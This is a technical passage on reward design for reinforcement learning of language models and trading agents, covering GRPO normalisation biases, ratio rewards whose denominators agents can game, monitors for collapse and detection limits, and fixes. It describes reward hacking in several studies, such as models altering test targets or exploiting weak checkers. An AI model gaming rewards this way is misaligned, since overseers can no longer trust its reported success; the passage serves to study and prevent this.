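Standard GRPO also divides by the number of tokens in each answer. If answer $i$ has $L_i$ tokens and an advantage of $A_i$, the update at the start of a training step is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla\log\pi(o_{i,t})$$

where $o_{i,t}$ is the answer's $t$-th token. An advantage of −1 becomes a penalty of 0.01 per token for an answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 per token for an answer of 1,000. The penalties add up to 1 in both cases. Without the division, however, every token would receive the full penalty of 1, so the division weakens the push against the longer answer ten times as much.

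Suppose a model produces two wrong answers to the same question equally often, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000. Training discourages the short one more strongly, so wrong answers tend to become longer. Right answers tend to become shorter, because a short right answer receives a larger reward per token. The Sharpe ratio has a similar reversal, since higher volatility raises the ratio when the mean return is negative.

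Dividing by length makes the update favour longer wrong answers, which take more compute to generate and longer to read. This is not strictly reward hacking, because both wrong answers still earn a reward of 0 and the model gains no measured reward by writing more.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this bias may help explain why answers get longer during reinforcement learning, which people had often interpreted as a sign of better reasoning. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which divides by neither length nor the group's standard deviation.

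Answers grew longer in both runs as the reward increased. When the reward began to level off, GRPO's answers kept growing, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on test questions were also much shorter. In a similar comparison with a Llama model, answers again grew less under Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, these experiments cannot show how much of the difference came from removing the division by length.

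The problem also occurs in PPO implementations. Liu and colleagues examined five popular open-source ones and found that all of them divided by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it is harmless.

### Later tests of the length effect

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They kept the division by the group's standard deviation and compared two ways of averaging over tokens. One divided by the length of each answer, as GRPO does, and the other divided by the total number of tokens in the group.

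Dividing by each answer's length made training unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and wrong answers were much longer than right ones. Another method that divides the same way had the same problem. Training with this division was stable on a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much answer lengths varied within a prompt. When lengths vary more, dividing by them weights the answers more unequally. At the start of training, the standard deviation of length was 1.10 times the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 0.45 times for the other model.

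Smaller studies have found similar results. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), which used 100 school mathematics questions, the average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens after brief GRPO training, while right answers stayed at about 212. A 5% increase on so few questions is weak evidence, especially without a comparison that removes only the length division.

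The bias may also be small in some settings. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it has little effect on GRPO training because right and wrong answers contribute roughly equally to an update. It finds the bias more serious in GSPO, a related method that limits updates for whole answers instead of individual tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applied Liu and colleagues' correction and repeated its comparison of learning from right and wrong answers, and the trends in performance did not change. That result concerns accuracy, but the bias could lengthen wrong answers without changing how many questions the model gets right.

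Answers can also become too long when training does not divide by their individual lengths. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the total-token average and no length penalty. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model's answers averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. A version trained with a length penalty got 24.7% right, with answers averaging about 6,600 tokens.

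Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Balanced Aggregation* that dividing by the total number of tokens creates its own bias. Suppose a group contains two right answers of 100 tokens each and two wrong answers of 1,000 tokens each. Every token has the same weight, so the wrong answers have ten times the total weight of the right ones, and the model learns mainly from the answers it should avoid.

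Huang and colleagues compared the two divisions using two models and two collections of mathematics problems, keeping everything else the same. They measured average accuracy on six tests of mathematics and programming.

| Model and training problems | Peak accuracy, each answer's length | Peak accuracy, total tokens | Final accuracy, each answer's length | Final accuracy, total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
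| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8% | 36.0% | 34.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1% | 35.4% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5% | 48.8% | 44.8% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1% | 48.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |

They conclude that the total-token division suits the larger model and GRPO's division suits the smaller one. The pattern is tentative, because the table has one exception for each model and most of the gaps are little more than a percentage point. Their explanation agrees with that of Nohara and colleagues. GRPO's division is more harmful when answers vary more in length, as the larger model's did. The smaller model had a larger gap in length between right and wrong answers, which makes the total-token division more harmful. A third method, which averages the tokens of right and wrong answers separately, had the highest final accuracy in three of the four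 settings.

### Comparison with a standard deviation

An agent can lower run time, like the standard deviation in a Sharpe ratio, by falsifying the measurement or by making a real change that harms the goal.

| Denominator | How the measurement can be false | Real change that can harm the goal | Does the measured reward rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of returns | Smoothed values, or a record with no crash | Trading less or discarding gains | Yes |
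| Run time | Work that the clock misses | Lower precision or a smaller task | Yes |
| Standard deviation of a group's rewards | Not the source of the problem | None needed, because the division changes the weights in the update | Not necessarily |
| Answer length in GRPO | Not the source of the problem, because the software counts the tokens | Longer wrong answers | No |

An agent rewarded on its Sharpe ratio usually loses some mean return when it stops taking risks, which lowers the numerator. In a speedup reward, however, the numerator is the reference program's run time, which the new program can't affect. Only the correctness test penalises a program for leaving out work, so a weak test makes the denominator much easier to exploit.

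A false run time is easier to disprove than a false standard deviation. An engineer can rerun the same program with a better clock, and if the measured time is shorter than the estimated minimum for the hardware, either the measurement or the estimate is wrong. But recalculating a standard deviation from the same returns cannot reveal a crash that is missing from those returns.

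## How to detect gains that come from the denominator

A ratio can rise because its numerator grew or because its denominator shrank, and logarithms separate the two. For a score $S = N/D$ in which both parts are positive,

$$\Delta \log S = \Delta \log N - \Delta \log D$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from one policy to the next. Suppose training cuts a policy's mean reward from 10 to 4 and its standard deviation from 5 to 1. The ratio doubles from 2 to 4, so its natural logarithm rises by 0.69. The numerator contributed −0.92 and the denominator contributed 1.61. The whole gain came from the smaller spread, while the mean fell by 60%.

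This calculation shows where the gain comes from, but not whether it is reward hacking. An owner who can borrow freely could hold the new policy at five times its size and earn 20 with a standard deviation of 5, twice what the old policy earned at the same standard deviation, but one who can't scale the policy up has lost 60% of the income.

The decomposition helps little with a speedup reward, because the whole gain comes from the denominator whether the new program is faster or the timer didn't measure all of its work. Only more accurate timing can distinguish these cases. The decomposition also can't be used when the mean is negative, because the logarithm is undefined, so the designer has to compare the two parts of the ratio directly.

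### Scoring the same policies again

Four further checks help to tell whether a gain comes from the denominator. They are based on the arithmetic of ratios rather than on experiments, so their error rates have not been measured.

One way to detect these gains is to fix the denominator in advance. Before training, the designer records the starting policy's standard deviation, 5 in this example, and divides every later policy's mean by it. The old policy scores 2 and the new one scores 0.8. If the training ratio rises while this score falls, the agent has given up reward for a smaller denominator. The same check works for a reward that divides the number of words in the target language by the total number of words. With a fixed denominator of 100 words, a text with 90 words in the target language scores 0.9, and a text of one word scores 0.01 instead of 1.

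A fixed denominator does not reward lower variability, so a useful hedge can fail this check. A reckless policy can also pass, since one with a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 50 would score 2.2, more than the original policy.

The check also fails if the data leave out a loss. The policy that loses 120 on 1% of steps earns about 1 a step in most 20-step windows, compared with 0.5 for the honest policy, so it scores higher even with a fixed denominator. To detect this, the designer can freeze both policies and run them for much longer than a training window or on held-out data. Pooling all the returns and dividing once then ranks the losing policy last.

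The longer run must be long enough to include the loss. A 95% chance of seeing the loss at least once takes about 300 steps if it occurs on 1% of steps, and about 3,000 if it occurs on 0.1%. Probabilistic and deflated Sharpe ratios cannot replace the extra data.

Overfitting can also cause a large drop on new data, so the drop alone doesn't prove hacking. Nägele and colleagues believed overfitting caused the drop in their stock-sector agents. Comparing such agents with others trained on raw profit would help distinguish the two causes, since overfitting alone should affect both groups.

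A policy that discards its best outcomes can pass a test over a window of any length, because it discards them every time. To find out whether the score rewards this, the designer can raise one of a policy's recorded outcomes, leave the others unchanged and recalculate the score. If the score falls, it is not monotonic. For a ratio of mean to standard deviation, this happens above $\mu + \sigma^2/\mu$, which is 12.5 for the original policy and only 4.25 for the new one. If the rewards are normally distributed, about 31% of the original policy's outcomes and 40% of the new policy's are above these thresholds.

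The designer should raise high outcomes as well as low ones, because raising only poor outcomes could make a faulty score look sound. If the score falls when the outcome rises, the measure is faulty, unless more is not better. For the machine that must deposit the same amount of material on every component, for example, a fall may be correct. Even if the measure is faulty, the agent may not have exploited it. To show that it has, someone has to find the agent turning down reward it could have had.

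The designer can also score policies that make no attempt at the task, such as doing nothing, holding cash or acting at random. The designer must score them with the same reward, window and floor as the trained agent. If one of these policies scores as well as the trained agent, the score does not distinguish attempting the task from not attempting it. This check would have caught the idle account with a ratio of 10,000 before training.

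Wang ran this kind of comparison in a synthetic world of rooms and devices. A policy that chose valid actions at random succeeded in 7.7% of 1,000 episodes. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded in 10.7% of 140 test episodes, which is too close to the random policy to count as a clear improvement. That agent had failed to learn, but it was not hacking the reward. Doing nothing can also be the best policy, as holding cash sometimes is. Even if the idle policies score badly, the agent may have found a more elaborate exploit.

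### What to log under group normalisation

Under GRPO, a policy can get worse while its total reward falls, as happened in Wang's experiments with the prediction bonus. A designer who looks only for suspicious increases in the score may therefore miss the problem. The warning signs are in the rewards within each group, before and after the division.

The simplest statistic is the share of groups whose rewards have almost no spread. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts a group as collapsed if its standard deviation is below a threshold, typically $10^{-6}$. Across 245 training runs on mathematics problems, the share of collapsed groups early in training explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy. But this statistic predicts stalled learning, not hacking, and it would not detect the prediction-bonus failure. Four failed rollouts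 with bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 have a standard deviation above 0.02, so the group does not count as collapsed even though it contains no successful attempt to learn from.

A high share of equal-reward groups is also common in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined a standard run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group, and 58.77% of the training steps produced groups with equal rewards. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late in the run.

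For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick give the share to expect. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers has no spread with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With four answers per prompt, the expected share of groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong is about 66% when the success rate is 10% or 90%, but only 12.5% when it is 50%. The designer should calculate this share for each prompt and then average the results. If half the prompts have a success rate of 10% and half have a rate of 90%, the expected share is 66%, not the 12.5% that their average success rate of 50% would give. If the observed share of groups with identical rewards is far below the expected one, something other than correctness is probably making the rewards differ.

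All-fail groups need a separate count based on the task reward alone, because a bonus can give failed attempts in the same group different total rewards. In Wang's healthy runs, the share of all-fail groups fell to about 25% as the agent learned, whereas it rose to 100% before the collapses. The count is less useful in tasks that give partial credit, such as WebShop.

In those tasks the designer can measure how much of the spread comes from each part of the reward. If $R$ is the total reward and $r_k$ is one of its terms, that term's share is

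$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

The shares add up to 1, though a term that offsets the others can have a negative share. Suppose the four failed rollouts have the same bonuses as before, and the third also loses 0.1 for an invalid action. The penalty then accounts for 87% of the spread and the bonus for 13%. Without the penalty, the bonus would account for all of it. The calculation should use the values that the algorithm normalises, which in Wang's software were the rewards for individual steps.

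Wang notes that this monitor would be possible because the terms enter the reward separately, but the runs recorded only each term's average, which can hide the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons about training language models, warns that training on a sum of rewards tends to concentrate on the one with the highest variance. It also advises against using the loss to judge progress. GRPO's advantages are centred on zero, so the loss can be near zero whether or not the model is learning.

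The last quantity to log is the size of the advantages, together with the raw rewards behind them, because a trivial bonus can get as large an advantage as an honest success. Size alone did not predict harm in Wang's experiments. The bonus contributed up to 0.098 to the advantages in the run without division, which stayed healthy. It contributed at most 0.077 in a run that normalised it separately and capped its contribution, yet that run ended with a success rate of 31.2%, about 20 points below the healthy run. Advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where nothing succeeded are a much clearer warning.

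### An early-warning rule

Wang also tested a rule for predicting collapse, based on three other statistics. The rule raises an alarm once all of the following have happened:

- The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, has declined.
- Its prediction accuracy has reached 0.95.
- Its episodes have reached 95% of the maximum length, or 47.5 of the 50 steps in ALFWorld.

The rule uses the whole history of the run because these signs appear one after another. Entropy alone would have given false alarms. It fell to 0.095 in the run without division while the agent was doing well, and to 0.04 in another run just before the success rate jumped from 28% to 59%.

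Wang chose the thresholds using four runs that had collapsed, then applied the fixed rule once to 14 other runs. The rule flagged all three that collapsed, 73, 53 and 13 steps before the success rate dropped to 6.5% or less and stayed there. It also flagged one of the 11 runs that looked healthy during training. The agent in that run received a bonus for its own reported confidence. It matched the ordinary agent's success rate late in training but scored about four points lower on the separate test of 140 games. It never collapsed, so the alarm may have been false or may have detected a milder problem.

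Three collapses are too few to establish how reliable the rule is. A rule that catches only 37% of collapses would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. Wang decided to combine the signs partly because of two of the healthy runs, so those runs were not independent tests. Five more runs with the prediction bonus, including both WebShop runs, collapsed after the evaluation, and Wang did not score them against the rule.

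The shortest warning, 13 steps, might also come too late. Wang measured success every five steps, so that warning spans only two or three measurements, and none of the late interventions in these experiments rescued an agent. The rule also applies only to agents that predict their next observation and have a step limit. It does not cover the 8-billion-parameter models that collapsed when Wang trained them directly on descriptions, because their episodes did not reach the maximum length.

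*RAGEN* (2025), which trained language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, found warning signs that do not depend on a prediction bonus. Entropy and the standard deviation of the rewards often fluctuated before performance fell, and a spike in the size of the gradient typically marked the point where collapse became irreversible. These signs can indicate that training is failing, but they do not identify the cause.

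Testing the model before training is not enough either. *SimHack* (2026) studied when hacking takes hold, defined as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack the reward. Changing the learning rate, the number of rollouts, or the choice and order of prompts could greatly alter how hacking developed, even when training started from the same model.

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) ran automated detectors for six categories of hacking on 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments. They caution that the consequences of false positives, changing conditions and agents that adapt make hacking harder to control in practice.

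### Measuring the true objective separately

The training reward can rise whether the policy is succeeding or failing. Suppose a policy earns 10 with a standard deviation of 5, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratio doubles to 4 if the policy earns 20 with the same standard deviation, but also if it earns only 4 with a standard deviation of 1. A designer who records only the ratio can't tell which has happened.

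*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar result for right-or-wrong rewards. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct answer. Its rewards are the same whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some of those same answers are wrong, so training produces the same answers, gradients and statistics in both cases. A monitor that uses only these records therefore raises an alarm equally often in both, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Collecting more records from the same checker does not help.

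They also demonstrated the problem with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace digits by a set of rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. The model had already seen examples of correct, hacked and rejected answers, so it did not have to discover the exploit. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

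This proof covers only monitors that learn about correctness from the checker, so some training statistics can still be useful. Wang's rule uses more information. Wang knows what completing a household task involves, so an agent that predicts perfectly but always runs out of time is suspicious, and the thresholds came from runs known to have failed. An engineer likewise needs to know the hardware to recognise an impossible run time.

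*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also argues that reward alone cannot distinguish good answers from exploitative ones. The researchers trained a detector on a reward model's internal activations, using good answers that had passed separate checks, and then used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of cheating on programming tests was 18.4%, compared with 56.9% under ordinary PPO. The model also passed slightly more held-out tests, 38.4% compared with 37.1%. These results suggest that the detector found real exploits, but they do not include the detector's error rate.

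Some measure of the true objective has to come from outside the training reward. For a trading agent, this could be average profit after costs, together with the largest loss. For a program, it could be the accuracy of the output and the run time on an independent clock. *Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) lists a growing gap between training reward and evaluation results as one of its warning signs, because the reward curve alone does not distinguish hacking from other failures. Overfitting can cause the same gap, so someone still needs to inspect the policy's behaviour.

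If checking every answer is impractical, the designer can check a random sample. When 5% of accepted answers are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. When 1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 300 checks. The results can also guide training. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked about a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates. After this, 95.2% of the model's test answers were correct.

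A small sample can still mislead, because a success rate near 50% measured over 32 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Wang's ordinary 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.8% over its last six checks of 32 games each, which made it look worse than the 4-billion-parameter agent. It scored 45.0% on the separate test of 140 games and no longer looked worse.

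## Changing the reward or the training to remove the incentive

### Subtracting a penalty for spread

A designer who wants steady results can subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean instead of dividing by the standard deviation. The score then stays finite when the variance is zero, and an agent with a negative mean reward can't improve its score just by increasing the variance. The designer also sets the weight on the variance, whereas under the ratio one small, very regular source of reward could raise that weight.

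But a variance penalty is still not monotonic. Suppose an outcome $x$ has probability $p$ and rises by a small amount $\delta$. The score $\mu - \beta\sigma^2$ changes by

$$p\,\delta\,\big[1 - 2\beta(x-\mu)\big]$$

so it falls whenever $x$ is more than $1/(2\beta)$ above the mean. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the policy that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 11 otherwise scores 0.2. Replacing the 11 with a 2 raises the score to 1.08.

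The right weight also depends on the unit of reward. Luo and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies the mean by $c$ but the variance by $c^2$, which can change the best policy. With $\beta$ at 0.2, the high-earning policy scores 5, the hedged policy 4.75 and the steady policy about 1. If the designer records the same rewards in a unit one tenth the size, multiplying every reward by 10, the scores become −400, −65 and 9.8, and the steady policy scores highest.

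Penalising variance makes agents steadier. In *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, Panda, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a penalty in a case study of superconductor manufacturing, where it cut the variability of the product's critical current by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%. Their method avoids training a second network to estimate the variance. One version instead measures how much the agent's value estimates have changed during learning, on the assumption that they change more where returns vary more. The proof of convergence requires only that this measure stay bounded, so an agent could converge while penalising something other than the variance of its return.

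### Gini deviation

To avoid squaring large rewards, which kept agents from their goal in the maze, Luo and colleagues replaced the variance with the Gini deviation. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two independent draws from the same policy's returns, the two measures are

$$\text{Gini deviation} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,|X_1 - X_2|, \qquad \text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,(X_1 - X_2)^2$$

Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the Gini deviation by ten, so a change of unit no longer changes the best policy. The Gini deviation is also at most 58% of the standard deviation. (The 2023 paper prints this inequality with the variance in place of the standard deviation, which is not true in general.)

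The agent maximises the mean minus $\lambda$ times the Gini deviation. When $\lambda$ is 1, this score equals the average of the smaller of two draws, because the smaller of two numbers is their midpoint minus half the gap between them. For any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, the score is a weighted average of the mean and the average smaller draw. Raising an outcome cannot lower either of these, so it cannot lower the score.

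| Policy | Mean | Gini deviation | Score, $\lambda = 1$ | Score, $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 11 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.92 |

When $\lambda = 2$, the worse policy again scores higher, so a designer who raises $\lambda$ above 1 to get more caution loses the guarantee.

To train on this score, the algorithm ranks the returns. The Gini deviation equals

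$$\int_0^1 F^{-1}(\alpha)\,(2\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha$$

where $F^{-1}(\alpha)$ is the return that a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes do not exceed. The worst return gets a weight of −1 and the best a weight of +1, so an extreme return counts in proportion to its size rather than its square. Luo and colleagues tested the method in mazes, lunar landing and simulated robot tasks. They report high returns with low spread in settings where variance-based methods failed to learn a reasonable policy.

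In *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared nine measures of spread and improved the earlier, biased gradient estimate. Variance-based measures led to unstable updates, while Gini deviation and CVaR deviation (the gap between the mean and the average of the worst outcomes) performed consistently across tasks. These experiments support the claim that Gini deviation is easier to train on. Its protection against discarding reward follows from the algebra and holds only when the weight is at most 1.

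### Measures that never penalise a gain

The monotone Sharpe ratio keeps the division but removes the incentive to discard reward. It gives infinite scores to policies that never lose, but a designer can avoid this by subtracting a target from every reward, so that falling short counts as a loss. The ranking then depends on the target chosen. With a target of 1.5, the policy that earns 1 or 11 has a monotone ratio of 0.17, while the one that earns 1 or 2 scores zero because its mean is below the target. Zhitlukhin assumes that the distribution of returns is known, so the measure does not account for a crash missing from the data.

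*Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* gives up the ratio entirely. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives its formula as

$$\hat\Theta = \frac{1}{(1-\rho)\,\Delta t}\,\ln\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\frac{1+r_t}{1+r_{f,t}}\right]^{1-\rho}\right)$$

Here $r_t$ is the return in period $t$, $r_{f,t}$ is the risk-free return, $T$ is the number of periods, and $\Delta t$ is the length of each period in years. $\rho$ sets the aversion to risk and is usually between 2 and 4 in published applications.

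The sum is the average satisfaction of an investor with a power utility function, who gets some satisfaction from every further gain but less than from the one before. The logarithm and the factor in front convert this average into a return. According to *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, the result is equivalent to a guaranteed return above the risk-free rate, so a score of 2% means the investor would accept a guaranteed 2% above that rate in place of the risky record.

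Rácz lists four properties that make the measure resistant to gaming. It rises with every return, so discarding a gain cannot help. It is concave, so further gains count for less and adding risk without extra return lowers it. Each period contributes a separate term, so a manager who has been lucky cannot improve the score just by cutting risk for the rest of the year. Its power form keeps it consistent with standard models of market prices.

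The table compares the measure with the Sharpe ratio, using $\rho = 3$, a risk-free rate of zero and per-period scores. The first two rows use Černý's payoffs, whose three outcomes have probabilities of one sixth, one half and one third.

| Returns | Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure |
|---|---|---|
| −1%, 1% or 2% | 1 | 0.98% |
| −1%, 1% or 11% | 0.8 | 3.59% |
| 10% in each of 99 months | Undefined | 9.53% |
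| The same 99 months, then −100% | 0.81 | Minus infinity |

The measure ranks the first two payoffs correctly and gives the ruined fund the lowest possible score. But one month earlier, before the loss, it gave the same fund an excellent score.

The measure also removes the reward for doing very little. When log returns are normally distributed, it subtracts half of $\rho$ times the variance to account for risk. With $\rho$ at 3, an agent fully invested in a market that earns 6% above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 18%, scores about 1.1%. An agent that invests only 1% of its money scores about 0.06%, although both have a Sharpe ratio of one third. With $\rho$ at 4, the fully invested agent scores about −0.5% and the ranking reverses, so the designer must know how cautious the owner is to choose $\rho$.

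Smoothing reported returns slightly raises the manipulation-proof score, although Rácz writes that it cannot. For a fund whose monthly return is 3% or −1% with equal probability, reporting two-month averages raises the Sharpe ratio by 41% and the manipulation-proof score from 0.94% to 0.97%. The penalty for rare losses can also be small. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* finds that, with a monthly volatility of 6% and $\rho$ at 3, one unit of negative skew raises the cost of risk by only about 3%.

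Each period contributes one term, so a designer could use that term as the reward for the step, without a running mean or standard deviation. The argument for this comes from investment theory, not from experiments with learning agents. A single total loss would make the reward infinitely negative, so training would need a lower limit on the reward.

### Solving the ratio exactly

Ma and colleagues keep the Sharpe ratio as the objective but remove the approximation. In each round of Dinkelbach's method, the agent maximises its squared mean reward minus a weight times the reward's variance. The Sharpe ratio rises each round and converges to the highest achievable value, whereas earlier policy-gradient methods guaranteed only a local optimum. The method works for both long-run average and discounted rewards.

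This removes errors such as the differential Sharpe ratio's exaggerated penalty for a large gain, but the agent still has an incentive to shrink the denominator. A better search makes it more likely to find a policy that does so.

Ma and colleagues must exclude zero-variance policies, which can also rule out a good choice. Suppose one policy always earns 9.9, and the only alternative earns 10 on average with a standard deviation of 5. Subtracting the risk-free 9.9 gives the alternative a ratio of 0.1/5 = 0.02. The exact method selects it, although many cautious owners would prefer the certain 9.9.

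### Floors, windows and fixed denominators

A floor limits how much an agent can gain from a small denominator, but only if the floor is large enough. The table compares the idle account with an ordinary policy when the designer adds the floor to the standard deviation. The idle account earns 0.01% a day with a standard deviation of zero, so its score is 0.01% divided by the floor. The ordinary policy has a daily standard deviation of 1% and a ratio of 0.063.

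| Floor | Idle account | Ordinary policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001% | 10,000 | 0.063 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.062 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.057 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.031 |

The ordinary policy scores higher only when the floor exceeds about 0.19%, nearly a fifth of that policy's standard deviation. A floor chosen only to prevent division by zero is far too small. But as the floor grows, the score depends less on risk, and eventually it is little more than the mean divided by a constant. The designer also has to change the floor whenever the unit of reward changes.

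The same applies to GRPO. For the four failed rollouts with bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, adding a floor of 1 to the standard deviation reduces the largest advantage from 1.16 to 0.03. When one of four rollouts earns 10 and the others earn nothing, the same floor reduces the successful rollout's advantage only from 1.5 to 1.25.

A longer window makes an idle or lucky record less common. An agent that trades on 5% of days is idle in 36% of 20-day windows but in only 5% of 60-day windows. The designer should lengthen the window by adding more returns, keeping the period each return covers the same. But a long window reacts slowly when the market or the policy changes, since old returns stay in the denominator.

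With a lagged window, the designer calculates the standard deviation from earlier returns only, so today's action can affect later denominators but not today's. A gain of 1% earns a reward of 10 if the agent's returns had a standard deviation of 0.1% over the previous 20 days, but only 1 if the standard deviation was 1%. An agent could therefore take small risks for a while and then one large risk. Using the market's past volatility instead removes this opportunity for an agent too small to move prices, as in the natural gas experiment, but the reward then no longer measures how steady the agent's own profits are.

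Fixing the denominator before training removes the incentive to manipulate it. Dividing every reward by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, so the agent maximises its mean reward. A designer who still wants the agent to be cautious has to add a separate penalty. When the denominator is a text's length, fixing it can also create an incentive to pad the text. For example, if the reward for using the target language is the number of words in that language divided by 100, a text with 200 such words scores 2. Capping the reward at 1 would stop this.

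### Changing how GRPO weights its groups

When the fault is in the update, the simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the spread of the rewards. This prevented the collapse under the prediction bonus and almost eliminated the overconfident forecasts, but it did not revive an agent that had already collapsed. It may also slow learning when prompts vary in difficulty, and it lets prompts with widely spread rewards dominate the others.

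Dividing by the spread of the whole batch keeps the size of updates steady without magnifying one group's trivial differences. Suppose a batch contains the four failed rollouts with small bonuses and the group with one success worth 10. The batch's standard deviation is about 3, so the best failure has an advantage of about 0.01 and the success about 2.5. A method of this kind also prevented the collapse in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. However, if every rollout in the batch fails, the batch's spread is as small as the group's, and the division magnifies the bonus again. A single enormous reward shrinks the updates for every other prompt.

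A designer can also drop groups that contain no useful comparison. Dropping groups in which every attempt failed, as judged by the task reward alone, also prevented the collapse. This takes more computation, because if a model solves a prompt 5% of the time, training needs roughly three groups of eight attempts to find one that contains a success.

None of these changes corrects a reward model that prefers the wrong answer. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from advantages without the division and then reduce the weight of unreliable ones. They consider how far the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer's advantage switched from positive to negative. For answer $j$, that distance is

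$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}$$

where $h_j$ is the reward model's internal description of the answer and $\bar h$ is the group's average description. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is now the size of error to guard against. If two answers are equally far from the average description, at a distance of 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.03, an advantage of 0.3 keeps 90% of its size while an advantage of 0.03 drops to zero.

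This is nearly the opposite of dividing by the group's spread, which enlarges small differences. In tests on summarising and following instructions, the method had a higher win rate than its competitors in most settings. It protects only against errors that a small change in the last layer could reverse, so a reward model that is confidently wrong would still mislead the policy.

### Why a larger penalty may not deter a hack

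Another remedy is to check some answers more carefully and penalise any hacks found. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, show that dividing by the group's spread limits what such a penalty can do. Just as a lone success's advantage has a ceiling, no advantage in a group of $K$ answers can fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, however large the penalty. As the penalty on one answer grows, the advantage of every other answer, including any hack the audit missed, approaches $+1/\sqrt{K}$.

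In Countdown-Code, one of the two test environments, a model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The model can cheat by changing the target in its own file. An answer that passes the simple test earns a reward of 1.2, and a well-formed answer that fails earns 0.2. Suppose four of eight answers are hacks, four are failures, and the audit catches one hack.

| Reward for the caught hack | Its advantage | Each missed hack | Each honest failure |
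|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.72 | 1.21 | −0.72 |
| −0.8 | −1.77 | 1.06 | −0.35 |
| −5.94 | −2.42 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| −100 | −2.47 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Enlarging the penalty from −5.94 to −100 barely changes the caught hack's advantage, and the missed hacks still gain. The figure of −5.94 comes from a standard correction for auditing only 28% of passing answers, which enlarges the penalty so that the average reward matches that of auditing everything. After the division, the average advantages no longer match. With four hacks and four failures, the hacks' advantages, summed and divided by the group size, are +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 with a full one. Under the enlarged penalty, this figure averages +0.016, so the update hardly discourages hacking.

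Auditing every passing answer in a group works better. If all the passing answers are hacks and are rewarded the same as honest failures, every advantage is zero and the policy does not change. Li and colleagues instead set a hack's reward as far below an honest failure's as a pass's is above it, at −0.8. This exactly reverses the advantages, so the update discourages the hacks as strongly as it would have encouraged them. With the division and no floor, any hack reward below the honest failure's 0.2 has the same effect in such a group, because the division cancels the size of the penalty.

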